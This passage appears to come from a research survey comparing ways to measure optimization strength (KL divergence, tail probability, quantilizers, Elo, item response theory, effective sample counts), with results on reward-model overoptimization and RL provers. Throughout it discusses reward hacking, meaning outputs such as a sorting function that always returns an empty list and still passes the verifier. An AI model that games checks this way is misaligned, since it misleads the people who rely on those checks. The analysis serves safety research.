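The probability that the search returns a given proof is hard to calculate because the search can reach the same proof by many routes. Counting how often each proof appears across repeated runs gives a good estimate if the runs keep returning the same few proofs, but very little information if every run returns a new one.

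The tail probability is much easier to estimate because it requires only the guiding model's success rate. If the model completes any valid proof in 1 of 50 attempts without search, a successful search scores ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The divergence of the search that always returns the same proof is 3 nats higher because that search returns one particular proof instead of any valid one.

### Tail probability, divergence and density ratio

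The tail probability, the KL divergence and the maximum density ratio are different quantities, though people often treat them as the same. The maximum density ratio is the largest factor by which optimization raises the probability of any single output. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) peaks at n when u = 1, so the logarithm of the maximum ratio is ln n. No output can be more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw, because best-of-n must return one of its n draws.

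An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose we rank programs by speed, and ties hardly matter. A program P is faster than 99.9% of baseline draws and has a baseline probability of one in a billion. All scores in the table are in nats.

| Optimizer | Average tail-probability score | KL divergence | Log of maximum density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| one baseline draw | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
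| best-of-1,000 | 7.49 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| random draw from the top 0.1% | 7.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| always P | 6.91 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| P 1% of the time, otherwise a baseline draw | 1.06 | 0.15 | 16.1 |

A single draw from the baseline scores 1 nat on average on Yudkowsky's measure, even though no optimization has taken place. MacDermott points out in a follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, that the average is zero only for an optimizer that always returns the worst outcome.

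In the last row, the divergence is close to zero even though P has become ten million times as likely. KL divergence is an average, so a huge change in the probability of a rare output barely affects it. An estimate from samples could miss the change altogether, since 50 samples from this optimizer would contain no copy of P about 60% of the time.

The maximum density ratio limits how much harm selection can add. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this property to design an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, rather than choosing the best action. The random draw from the top 0.1% in the table is a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

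A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody thought to specify. The limit is 10 times the baseline's expected harm when the quantilizer samples from the top 10% of actions, and 100 times when it samples from the top 1%. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

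Best-of-n has the same guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. In the sorting example, the baseline returns an unintended solution with probability 0.0002, so best-of-10 returns one with probability at most 0.002.

The guarantee is weak when the baseline often makes errors, because selection could make them up to ten times as frequent. *When to use quantilization* defends the approach by arguing that people who write an objective may overlook some failures, but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. A search that chooses from the better half of its options at each of 30 steps could make one sequence of steps 2^30 (about a billion) times as likely as under the baseline.

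### Why selection is an attractive measure

These scores don't depend on hardware or prices. If engineers make a prover return the same proofs in half the time, its scores stay the same. The scores also apply to sampling, training and tree search, whereas a count of attempts means something different for each.

Selection scores also avoid some of the problems with counting wasted effort. A program that resubmits the same rejected proof for an hour has a tail-probability score of zero. Its KL divergence from the baseline is above zero, however, because always returning one rejected proof changes the distribution of outputs, and divergence measures the size of that change whether or not the outputs have improved.

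The best argument for measuring selection is that it describes the effect on the outputs, which is what matters for unintended solutions. Two systems that return every output with the same probability return unintended solutions equally often, even if one is a solver and the other a trained model. Matching two systems on any count of resources does not guarantee this. However, a single score only summarizes the output distribution, so two optimizers with the same score can still differ in how often they return unintended solutions.

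KL divergence also limits how much an optimizer can improve on its baseline. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the gain in expected true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard inequality puts the limit at √(KL/2), so a policy 0.02 nats from its baseline can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points and is no longer informative, and the divergence in a search for rare proofs will usually be much larger than that.

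### Disputes over the baseline

The most common objection is that someone has to choose the baseline. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but to measure the difference we first have to decide how likely a taco was in each place by default.

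The choice of baseline can change a score greatly. Suppose exactly one program of 20 tokens is acceptable. If the baseline picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, finding the program scores 20 × ln 50,000, or about 216 nats. If the baseline is a language model that writes the program once in a thousand draws, the score is about 6.9 nats.

Yudkowsky accepted that scores depend on the baseline, and used this to explain why people are often unimpressed by AI. We tend to measure from a human baseline, so we give little credit to solutions that seem obvious to us, even if a random process would almost never find them.

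The choice of baseline has little effect on how individual outcomes rank. If one outcome is better than another, it scores at least as high under any baseline, because every draw that matches or beats the better outcome also matches or beats the worse one. But the baseline does affect the size of the gap, and it can change the ranking of optimizers whose outputs vary between runs.

For language models, the obvious baseline is the model before training or search. This baseline works well for comparing two methods applied to the same model, but it can mislead in comparisons between models, because a better starting model gives a lower score for the same result. If the better model writes the 20-token program once in ten draws, finding that program scores only 2.3 nats.

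### Disputes over the ordering

We also have to know which outcomes an optimizer is pushing towards. For a person or an animal, Yudkowsky suggested using part of the evidence to infer preferences and the rest to test predictions based on them. A verifier makes this much easier, because accepted outputs rank above rejected ones. But this ranking may differ from what the person who wrote the specification wanted. A correct sorting program and a function that always returns the empty list both score 6.9 nats, because the verifier accepts both.

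An ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An optimizer that always gets the outcome worth 3 has a score of ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. One that gets 0 or 4, each half the time, averages 0.55 nats, although its expected value is 2 instead of 3.

Attempts to account for how much better some outcomes are than others have had problems. MacDermott considered weighting outcomes by how far they exceed the worst one, but the scores then depend on how bad the worst one is. Adding a terrible outcome that never happens would move the scores closer to Yudkowsky's, which ignore the size of these differences. John Wentworth proposed expressing expected utility as a number of bits, but doubling every utility doubles the number of bits even though the optimizer's preferences stay the same.

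*Optimisation Measures* contains a proof that the difficulty is general. MacDermott lists six reasonable conditions:

- The score changes smoothly with its inputs.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if expected utility has not changed.
- A higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
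- The score of a random mixture is the average of the scores of its parts.

Any measure that meets all six conditions is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the measure is the increase in the success rate over the baseline, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the baseline. This result does not apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which meets only the two conditions about constants and the one about mixtures.

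Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, suggested dropping the condition about mixtures. Garrabrant's score is the smallest divergence from the baseline needed to reach an equally high expected utility. A trained model gets no credit for irrelevant changes, such as putting more comments in the code it writes.

However, this version averages the log ratio over the baseline's outputs instead of the optimizer's. If the baseline passes a verifier 0.1% of the time, an optimizer that passes 50% of the time scores 0.69 nats and one that passes 99% of the time scores 4.6. An optimizer that always passes has an infinite score, so all perfectly reliable optimizers score the same.

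### Slow searches and easy problems

Other critics objected that a slow process and a fast one get the same score if they reach the same outcome. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search will usually score highest if we ignore the number of evaluations and the time they take.

This objection came up again in *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum discussion from 2012. One reply was that the score already reflects time limits, because they affect the outcome. If someone will destroy a machine in a year, and its exhaustive search would take ten years, the machine achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic largely accepted this, provided that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

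Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing the score by the resources used, to measure intelligence rather than power. In a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of the essay, Richard Kennaway asked whether the unit should be bits per second, then noted that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. Another problem is that the same method can get very different rates. Best-of-n scores 0.14 nats per sample at n = 10 and only 0.00017 at n = 60,000.

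Another participant in the 2012 discussion compared two tasks: finding the number to add to a given number to reach a required sum, and satisfying a logical formula, as SAT solvers do. We can set up the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, which means that solving either one earns the same score. But the first needs only subtraction, while nobody knows a fast method for every case of the second.

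Yudkowsky answered a similar objection in the comments in 2008 by saying that the measure describes how small a target the optimizer hit. How hard that target is to find depends on the search method, so a problem that one method fails to solve may be trivial for another.

This supports the definition, but also means that a high score on one problem may not predict success on another. Using a language model as the baseline helps because the model will usually get the subtraction right on its first draw, so solving it scores almost nothing. Solving a formula that the model rarely satisfies scores much higher, even if a SAT solver would satisfy it in milliseconds.

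## The case for measuring strength by results

Someone who needs a proof mainly wants to know which prover is most likely to find it. A prover's compute use and its distance from a baseline distribution are at best clues to that. Proponents of the third view therefore rank optimizers by what they solve, regardless of how much compute they use or how they select candidates.

Resource counts can be a poor guide to this ranking. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares a prover with 4 billion parameters and 2,048 attempts per theorem to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had 671 billion parameters and 8,192 attempts. The smaller prover proved two more of the 244 theorems in MiniF2F.

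We can also use results when other measures are unavailable. For example, we can count the theorems that the commercial agent Aristotle proves even though its computation is hidden, and the problems that an enumerative solver solves even if it has no baseline distribution.

The simplest score is the share of problems solved, but it depends on the choice of problems and barely distinguishes systems that solve nearly all of them. h1 solved 99.7% of PutnamBench, so even a far stronger prover could score only 0.3 percentage points higher. One participant in *How to measure optimisation power* pointed to a more general definition, which averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs. Nobody can compute that average, and it depends on the probability we assign to each program. Elo ratings, item response theory and the effective sample count are more practical.

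### Elo ratings

Another participant in the same discussion suggested letting optimizers compete and seeing which one wins. Chess players do this with Elo ratings. Each player has a number R, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated player odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. We estimate the ratings by finding the values that make the observed results most likely.

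Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Elo ratings to compare training with search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a tree search, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. These versions played about 700 million games against one another. Over the range where extra compute helped, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. On the largest board, a model trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same rating. Training and search can be compared this way because Elo ratings depend only on the results of games.

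At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about 70% of games. Jones noticed that this is close to the win rate in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that game exactly two thirds of the time.

The toy game is best-of-n against best-of-m. The highest of all n + m draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m), which means odds of n to m. The Elo formula converts these odds into a lead of

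400 · log₁₀(n/m)

points, a result that Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, state as a theorem. Ten times as many samples are always worth 400 points, and adding one nat to ln n is worth about 174. For best-of-n, then, Elo and nats of selection are nearly the same scale in different units.

Liu and colleagues use the 400-point line as a reference for coding agents. They ran four agents on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics chips, and compared the best solutions found at different token budgets. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. By 100 million tokens, all four were gaining less than that, so it would have been better to use additional tokens on fresh attempts. The same method can rate people. In one programming contest, the ten best human contestants overtook both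 agents compared with them after several days.

These tasks give continuous scores. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, two successful runs tie, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose a tie counts as half a win on the earlier sorting task, where the baseline passes with probability 0.001. In a direct comparison, best-of-10,000 leads best-of-1,000 by only 134 points instead of 400, and best-of-100,000 is practically level with best-of-10,000.

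Elo ratings are also relative. Adding 100 points to every player's rating doesn't change any prediction, so researchers have to fix one point on the scale. Jones set perfect play to zero, while *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which rates agents on single-player tasks through simulated matches, sets random behaviour to zero. A more serious limit is that Elo assumes a consistent order of strength. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one other and loses to the third, so the ratings are meaningless. Solvers can come close to this lack of order when one does better on arrays and another on bit-manipulation puzzles.

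### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who answered different questions. It estimates the ability of each solver and the difficulty of each problem together. A common version is

P(solver i solves problem j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the solver's ability, bⱼ is the problem's difficulty, and aⱼ describes how sharply the problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. With aⱼ = 1, a solver of ability 2 has a 73% chance on a problem of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4. If aⱼ is the same for every problem, this is the Elo formula in different units, with each problem as an opponent.

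Unlike a simple percentage, this method can place two provers on the same scale even if they attempted different problems, as long as other provers link the two sets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, without assuming any relationship between capability and training compute.

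Difficulty estimates would be little use if they changed with every new solver. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tests whether they do, using 12 language models on problems from AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. It removes one model at a time and estimates the difficulties again. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91.

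This is good evidence that difficulty is stable among language models, but quite different problems might be hard for a SAT solver. Even provers of the same kind can differ in which problems they fail to solve. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, sorted the MiniF2F theorems by how many of four runs of other provers had solved them. Burton then gave DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL prompts that suggested different ways to begin a proof, and it solved 17 more theorems overall. At least three of the four other runs had solved 15 of these. The prover had been failing on problems that were easy for other provers, which a single ability score would not show.

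### The effective sample count

To find how many baseline samples match an optimizer that succeeds with probability s, we start from the baseline's pass rate p. The chance that n samples all fail is (1 − p)^n. We set this equal to the optimizer's failure rate, 1 − s, and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

If p = 0.001 and a trained model passes with probability s = 0.5, then

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693

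so one sample from the trained model is worth about 693 from the baseline. At a success rate of 99%, the count rises to about 4,600. It is infinite for an optimizer that always succeeds, and no finite count exists if the baseline never does.

Published results allow the same comparison over a whole benchmark. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) found that, after further training, a prover did about as well with 128 attempts as the original model did with 1,024, so it needed about one-eighth as many attempts.

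The count can depend heavily on how researchers prompt the baseline. Burton found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base proved none of the MiniF2F theorems in 64 attempts each, so the count is not finite for any prover that proves some. But *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports 29.7% for the same model with 128 attempts and three worked examples in the prompt. The two evaluations also differ on the trained version, which proved 17.2% with 32 attempts in Burton's tests and 50.0% in the developers' own. Burton's test conditions are therefore probably part of the reason the base model proved nothing.

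### When the baseline overtakes

On a single problem, the effective sample count is a constant conversion factor. If one sample from the trained model is equivalent to 693 from the baseline, ten are equivalent to 6,930. But over a set of problems, the factor can change with the number of samples and can even fall below one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They compared models before and after this training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition.

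The trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the baselines generally overtook them between tens and hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter baseline led by about 9 points at 128 samples. Longer training tended to widen the gap at large sample counts, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
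|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |

The last row is an exception to the pattern, and there are others. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six training algorithms in the main comparison scored slightly higher than the baseline at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

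To see how curves can cross, suppose the baseline solves problem A with probability 0.1 and problem B with probability 0.01. Training raises the probability for A to 0.6 but lowers the probability for B to 0.0001.

| Samples per problem | Trained model | Baseline | Baseline samples needed to match the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 5.5% | about 7 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 37.3% | about 17 |
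| 100 | 50.5% | 81.7% | about 18 |

One sample from the trained model matches seven from the baseline, but a hundred match only eighteen. The trained model solves A almost at once and then gains nothing from further attempts, while the baseline keeps improving on B. The conversion factor is therefore 7 at one sample and 0.18 at a hundred, and which model is stronger also depends on the number of samples.

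Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that this kind of training produces no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and mostly makes existing ones more likely. In their tests on 30 AIME problems from 2024, the baseline solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the baseline also solved. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did raise performance at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a suitable curriculum.

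### Formal proofs

Lean is a better place to test the finding because it requires more than a correct final answer. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others, with k up to 512. Training considerably improved results from pass@1 to pass@16, but the trained model did worse than the original at large k. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reproduced this reversal and found that the two models' results crossed at about pass@16.

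He and colleagues traced the problem to rare proofs. To improve pass@N, training has to help with theorems that the model proves about once in N attempts. But GRPO mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a reward for acceptance does not encourage a model to preserve variety. A model that always repeats one accepted proof earns as much as one that samples from the filtered distribution, which keeps all accepted proofs in their original proportions.

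Changing the training method can remove the crossing. He et al. reduced the reward for accepted proofs that were already likely, which substantially improved results at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Kruszewski et al. trained towards the filtered distribution, using an objective that can be adjusted to favour covering all of it. With one setting, the trained model beat the starting model at every k up to 256. Plain GRPO made many problems easy but made others unsolvable within the same number of samples, whereas that setting made only three unsolvable.

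The crossing also does not appear in some results with much larger budgets. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* reports MiniF2F scores for the prover before and after reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per theorem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The earlier model scored 49.6% with 64 attempts, so 32 attempts after training were equivalent to between 64 and 128 before it, a factor of two to four. At 25,600 attempts the factor was more than four, since the trained model beat the earlier model's score at 102,400. Several of these scores vary by about half a point between runs, so the factors are rough. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the two models were nearly equal at 25,600 attempts, with 22.6% after training and 22.9% before. Crossing therefore occurs in formal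 proof, but it depends on the training method and the benchmark. Even without crossing, the factor varies with the number of attempts.

### Unintended solutions count as successes

Measuring strength by results also has a problem for studying unintended solutions. The verifier accepts these solutions, so they count as successes in Elo ratings, item response theory and effective sample counts.

In the sorting example, the baseline's pass rate is 0.001, of which correct programs account for 0.0008. Suppose one optimizer returns correct programs 40% of the time and unintended ones 10% of the time, while another returns 5% and 45%. Both pass half the time, so both have an effective sample count of 693. If we counted only correct programs, the first would have an effective sample count of about 638 and the second about 64.

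This can also create a false relationship between strength and unintended solutions. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct and 5% are unintended solutions, and the model then learns to return the empty list more often until unintended solutions reach 45%. Its effective sample count rises from about 105 to 693, although it is no better at sorting. A plot would show unintended solutions increasing with strength, but only because the measure of strength includes them. The proposal to use the proxy score as the measure of optimization has the same flaw.

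A smaller version of the problem affects the mathematics results in Yue and colleagues, where the checker tested only final answers. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems each model had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the baseline's six problems, after setting aside one ambiguous case, and for four of the trained model's six. For each model, the checker had therefore counted as solved at least one problem the model had not properly solved.

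Researchers could instead measure strength on problems with complete specifications and count unintended solutions on a separate set with weaker specifications. The two measurements would be independent, but the comparison would be useful only if strength on the first set carried over to the second.

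## The case against a single scale

Researchers can rank optimizers by resources, selection or results, but these rankings can disagree. Sceptics of a common scale conclude that strength has several dimensions and that researchers should report it separately for each method. Their main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which the same number of nats had very different effects under different optimization methods.

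### The 2022 reward-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied optimization against an imperfect judge. The judge was a reward model, a language model that has learned to predict which of two responses people will prefer. If developers optimize its score too hard, the responses eventually get worse by people's own standards. This is called overoptimization.

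Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized the responses of a GPT-3 model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

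They used two methods. One was best-of-n, with n up to 60,000. The other was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a model in many small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed a different law for each:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The score starts at zero, and the constants α and β take different values in each law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning law probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

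Further optimization starts to do harm where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented constants (α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning) that reproduce the pattern of the real results.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.91 |
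| Nats needed for a gold score of 1.25 | 6.25 | about 21 |
| Nats at the peak | 6.25 | about 106 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.55 |

In this example, a reinforcement-learning run 21 nats from its baseline is still improving, while best-of-n at the same KL divergence would have fallen back to a gold score of 0.35. We couldn't tell from the divergence alone which of these had happened. In the real experiment, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them.

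In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and found the same general pattern. Their largest best-of-n run used 12,500 samples, a divergence of about 8.4 nats, while their PPO runs reached as much as 150 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10^65 samples to match that. The researchers warn that the two scales differ, partly because they calculated the divergence differently for each method.

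They also trained five proxies and gave each response the lowest of their scores. Best-of-n then showed no overoptimization over the same range of nats. The harm at a given divergence therefore depends on how responses are scored as well as on the optimizer.

### Why equal divergence can mean unequal strength

Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms optimize, for two reasons. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving either score. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially.

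Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme example of wasted divergence in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the baseline. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise matched the baseline's reward, would be 13.35 nats from the baseline, further than best-of-60,000. Its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

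Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible at a given divergence, where the win rate is the chance of beating a baseline draw on the reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) calculates this maximum. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where u is the output's quantile and c sets the strength of selection. Best-of-n uses n·u^(n−1) instead. At a divergence of 1.40 nats, best-of-10 wins 90.91% of the time and the ideal policy wins 90.95%.

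This partly explains the 2022 result. If best-of-n is already close to the limit, a method that needs several times the divergence for the same gain must be changing many things that don't affect the reward. PPO has many chances to do this, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-n's grows only with ln n.

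The opposite problem, a large effect at almost no divergence, can arise when the baseline's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy's responses may be no better than the baseline's.

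For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability t^−3, for any t above 1. The average score is then 1.5. We now raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, keeping the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. These scores average 1,500, so they add 1.5 to the overall average and double it. The divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10^−9) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10^−9)) ≈ 0.013 nats

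If we instead raise the probability of scores above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−6, the average still doubles, but the divergence drops to about 0.00003 nats.

This probably isn't what happened in the 2022 experiment. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also proved that relaxing a penalty on KL divergence lets true quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They suspect errors aren't independent of quality in practice, because responses with large errors tend to have other features people dislike.

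### Changes that the estimate does not show

Two policies with similar KL divergences and win rates can produce very different outputs. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, using several methods that learn from pairs of better and worse responses. Some of the models that matched the win rate of their own method wrote responses nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences.

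The problem would remain even if the distance were calculated exactly, though noise in the estimate may contribute to it. If the baseline writes a long response one time in ten, a policy that always writes long responses, but is otherwise the same, is only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats away. A reader would notice that change immediately, but might see little difference in a policy that moved 20 nats through subtle changes in word choice.

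### Experiments with checkable answers

The 2022 experiment used a learned reward, whereas a verifier checks outputs against a fixed rule. The closest recent tests compare evolution strategies with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that often made provers worse at large sample counts. Evolution strategies are a form of stochastic search over a model's weights. In each round, the algorithm makes about 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best.

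Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by each method on four tasks in turn. In the first, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Before training, it solved 20.5% of these problems.

| Measurement | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy after training on Countdown | 75.1% | 74.5% |
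| KL divergence on Countdown from that training | 0.21 nats | 0.38 nats |
| KL divergence on chemistry from training on mathematics | 0.62 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Size of the change in weights after Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) after all four tasks, from 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |

Evolution strategies and GRPO were equally accurate on Countdown and had roughly comparable divergence on that task. Yet evolution strategies changed the weights 87 times as much, and training on mathematics with them caused much more drift in chemistry. This drift varied widely between runs, but its average, relative to the change on the trained task, was 2.3 times as high for evolution strategies as for GRPO. Instruction-following showed a different pattern from general knowledge, improving by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and falling by 1.3 with GRPO.

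These divergences are not on the same scale as the best-of-n divergences. Measured over whole answers, any policy that raises a pass rate from 20.5% to about 75% must diverge from its baseline by at least 0.67 nats, so the figures of 0.21 and 0.38 are probably averages per token. Hoy and colleagues also did not try to equalize the divergences, so this is only an approximate test of what happens at equal KL.

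Even the ranking by results is unstable for evolution strategies and GRPO. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested the same model on the same task and reported 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the reversal. A ranking based on either paper would partly reflect how well each group had tuned the two methods.

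### What carries over to a verifier

Some of this evidence depends on scores with no upper bound, but a verifier returns only pass or fail, so the heavy-tail theorem does not apply to the pass rate. At 0.013 nats, the square-root limit on improvement caps the rise in pass rate at about 8 percentage points for any policy.

The theorem can still apply to the harm that accepted outputs cause, because harm may have no upper limit. If one program in a billion passes the verifier and then deletes a company's records, a policy 0.013 nats from the baseline could return such programs one time in a thousand. The theorem could also apply when a verifier checks correctness and the optimizer then maximizes measured speed. A faulty timer might occasionally record a millionfold speed-up, and such errors could dominate the average.

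Best-of-n with a pass/fail verifier does not show the same rise and fall as the gold score. In the sorting example, all accepted programs have the same score, so best-of-n effectively chooses among them at random. Four in five accepted programs will be correct whether n is 10 or 10,000, and the chance of returning a correct program rises with n. With a learned reward, a larger n selects responses with more extreme scores, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong.

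The problem of irrelevant changes applies fully to program synthesis and proof search. Lean accepts a valid proof regardless of its variable names, and Dafny ignores comments. A trained prover could therefore move many nats from its baseline by changing its style, without proving any more theorems. Changing the length of its outputs could have the same effect, and would also change how much compute each attempt takes.

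### Replies in defence of a common measure

The 2022 experiment also contains good evidence for KL divergence as a measure within one method. Gao and colleagues found that α and β mostly changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let them predict the gold score. The gold score also peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Someone deciding when to stop a particular kind of training can therefore use nats without comparing them with nats from another method.

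The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defends some comparisons between methods, noting that researchers can measure KL divergence for both best-of-n and PPO. But being able to measure it for both doesn't show that equal divergences mean equal optimization.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more substantial defence in *RL's Razor*. They trained models by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the models forgot about other tasks, and the same curve fitted both methods. The curve explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

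This is evidence that KL divergence can be a common scale for side effects, but it is also evidence against using KL divergence as a scale of strength, because supervised fine-tuning usually moved further from the baseline than reinforcement learning did at equal accuracy on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also define the divergence in the opposite direction from the 2022 experiment, averaging over the baseline's outputs, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The relationship between divergence and forgetting may not hold for every method. Abdi and colleagues found that forgetting increased with divergence under evolution strategies but found no such association under GRPO, though they tested this with only one model and one earlier task.

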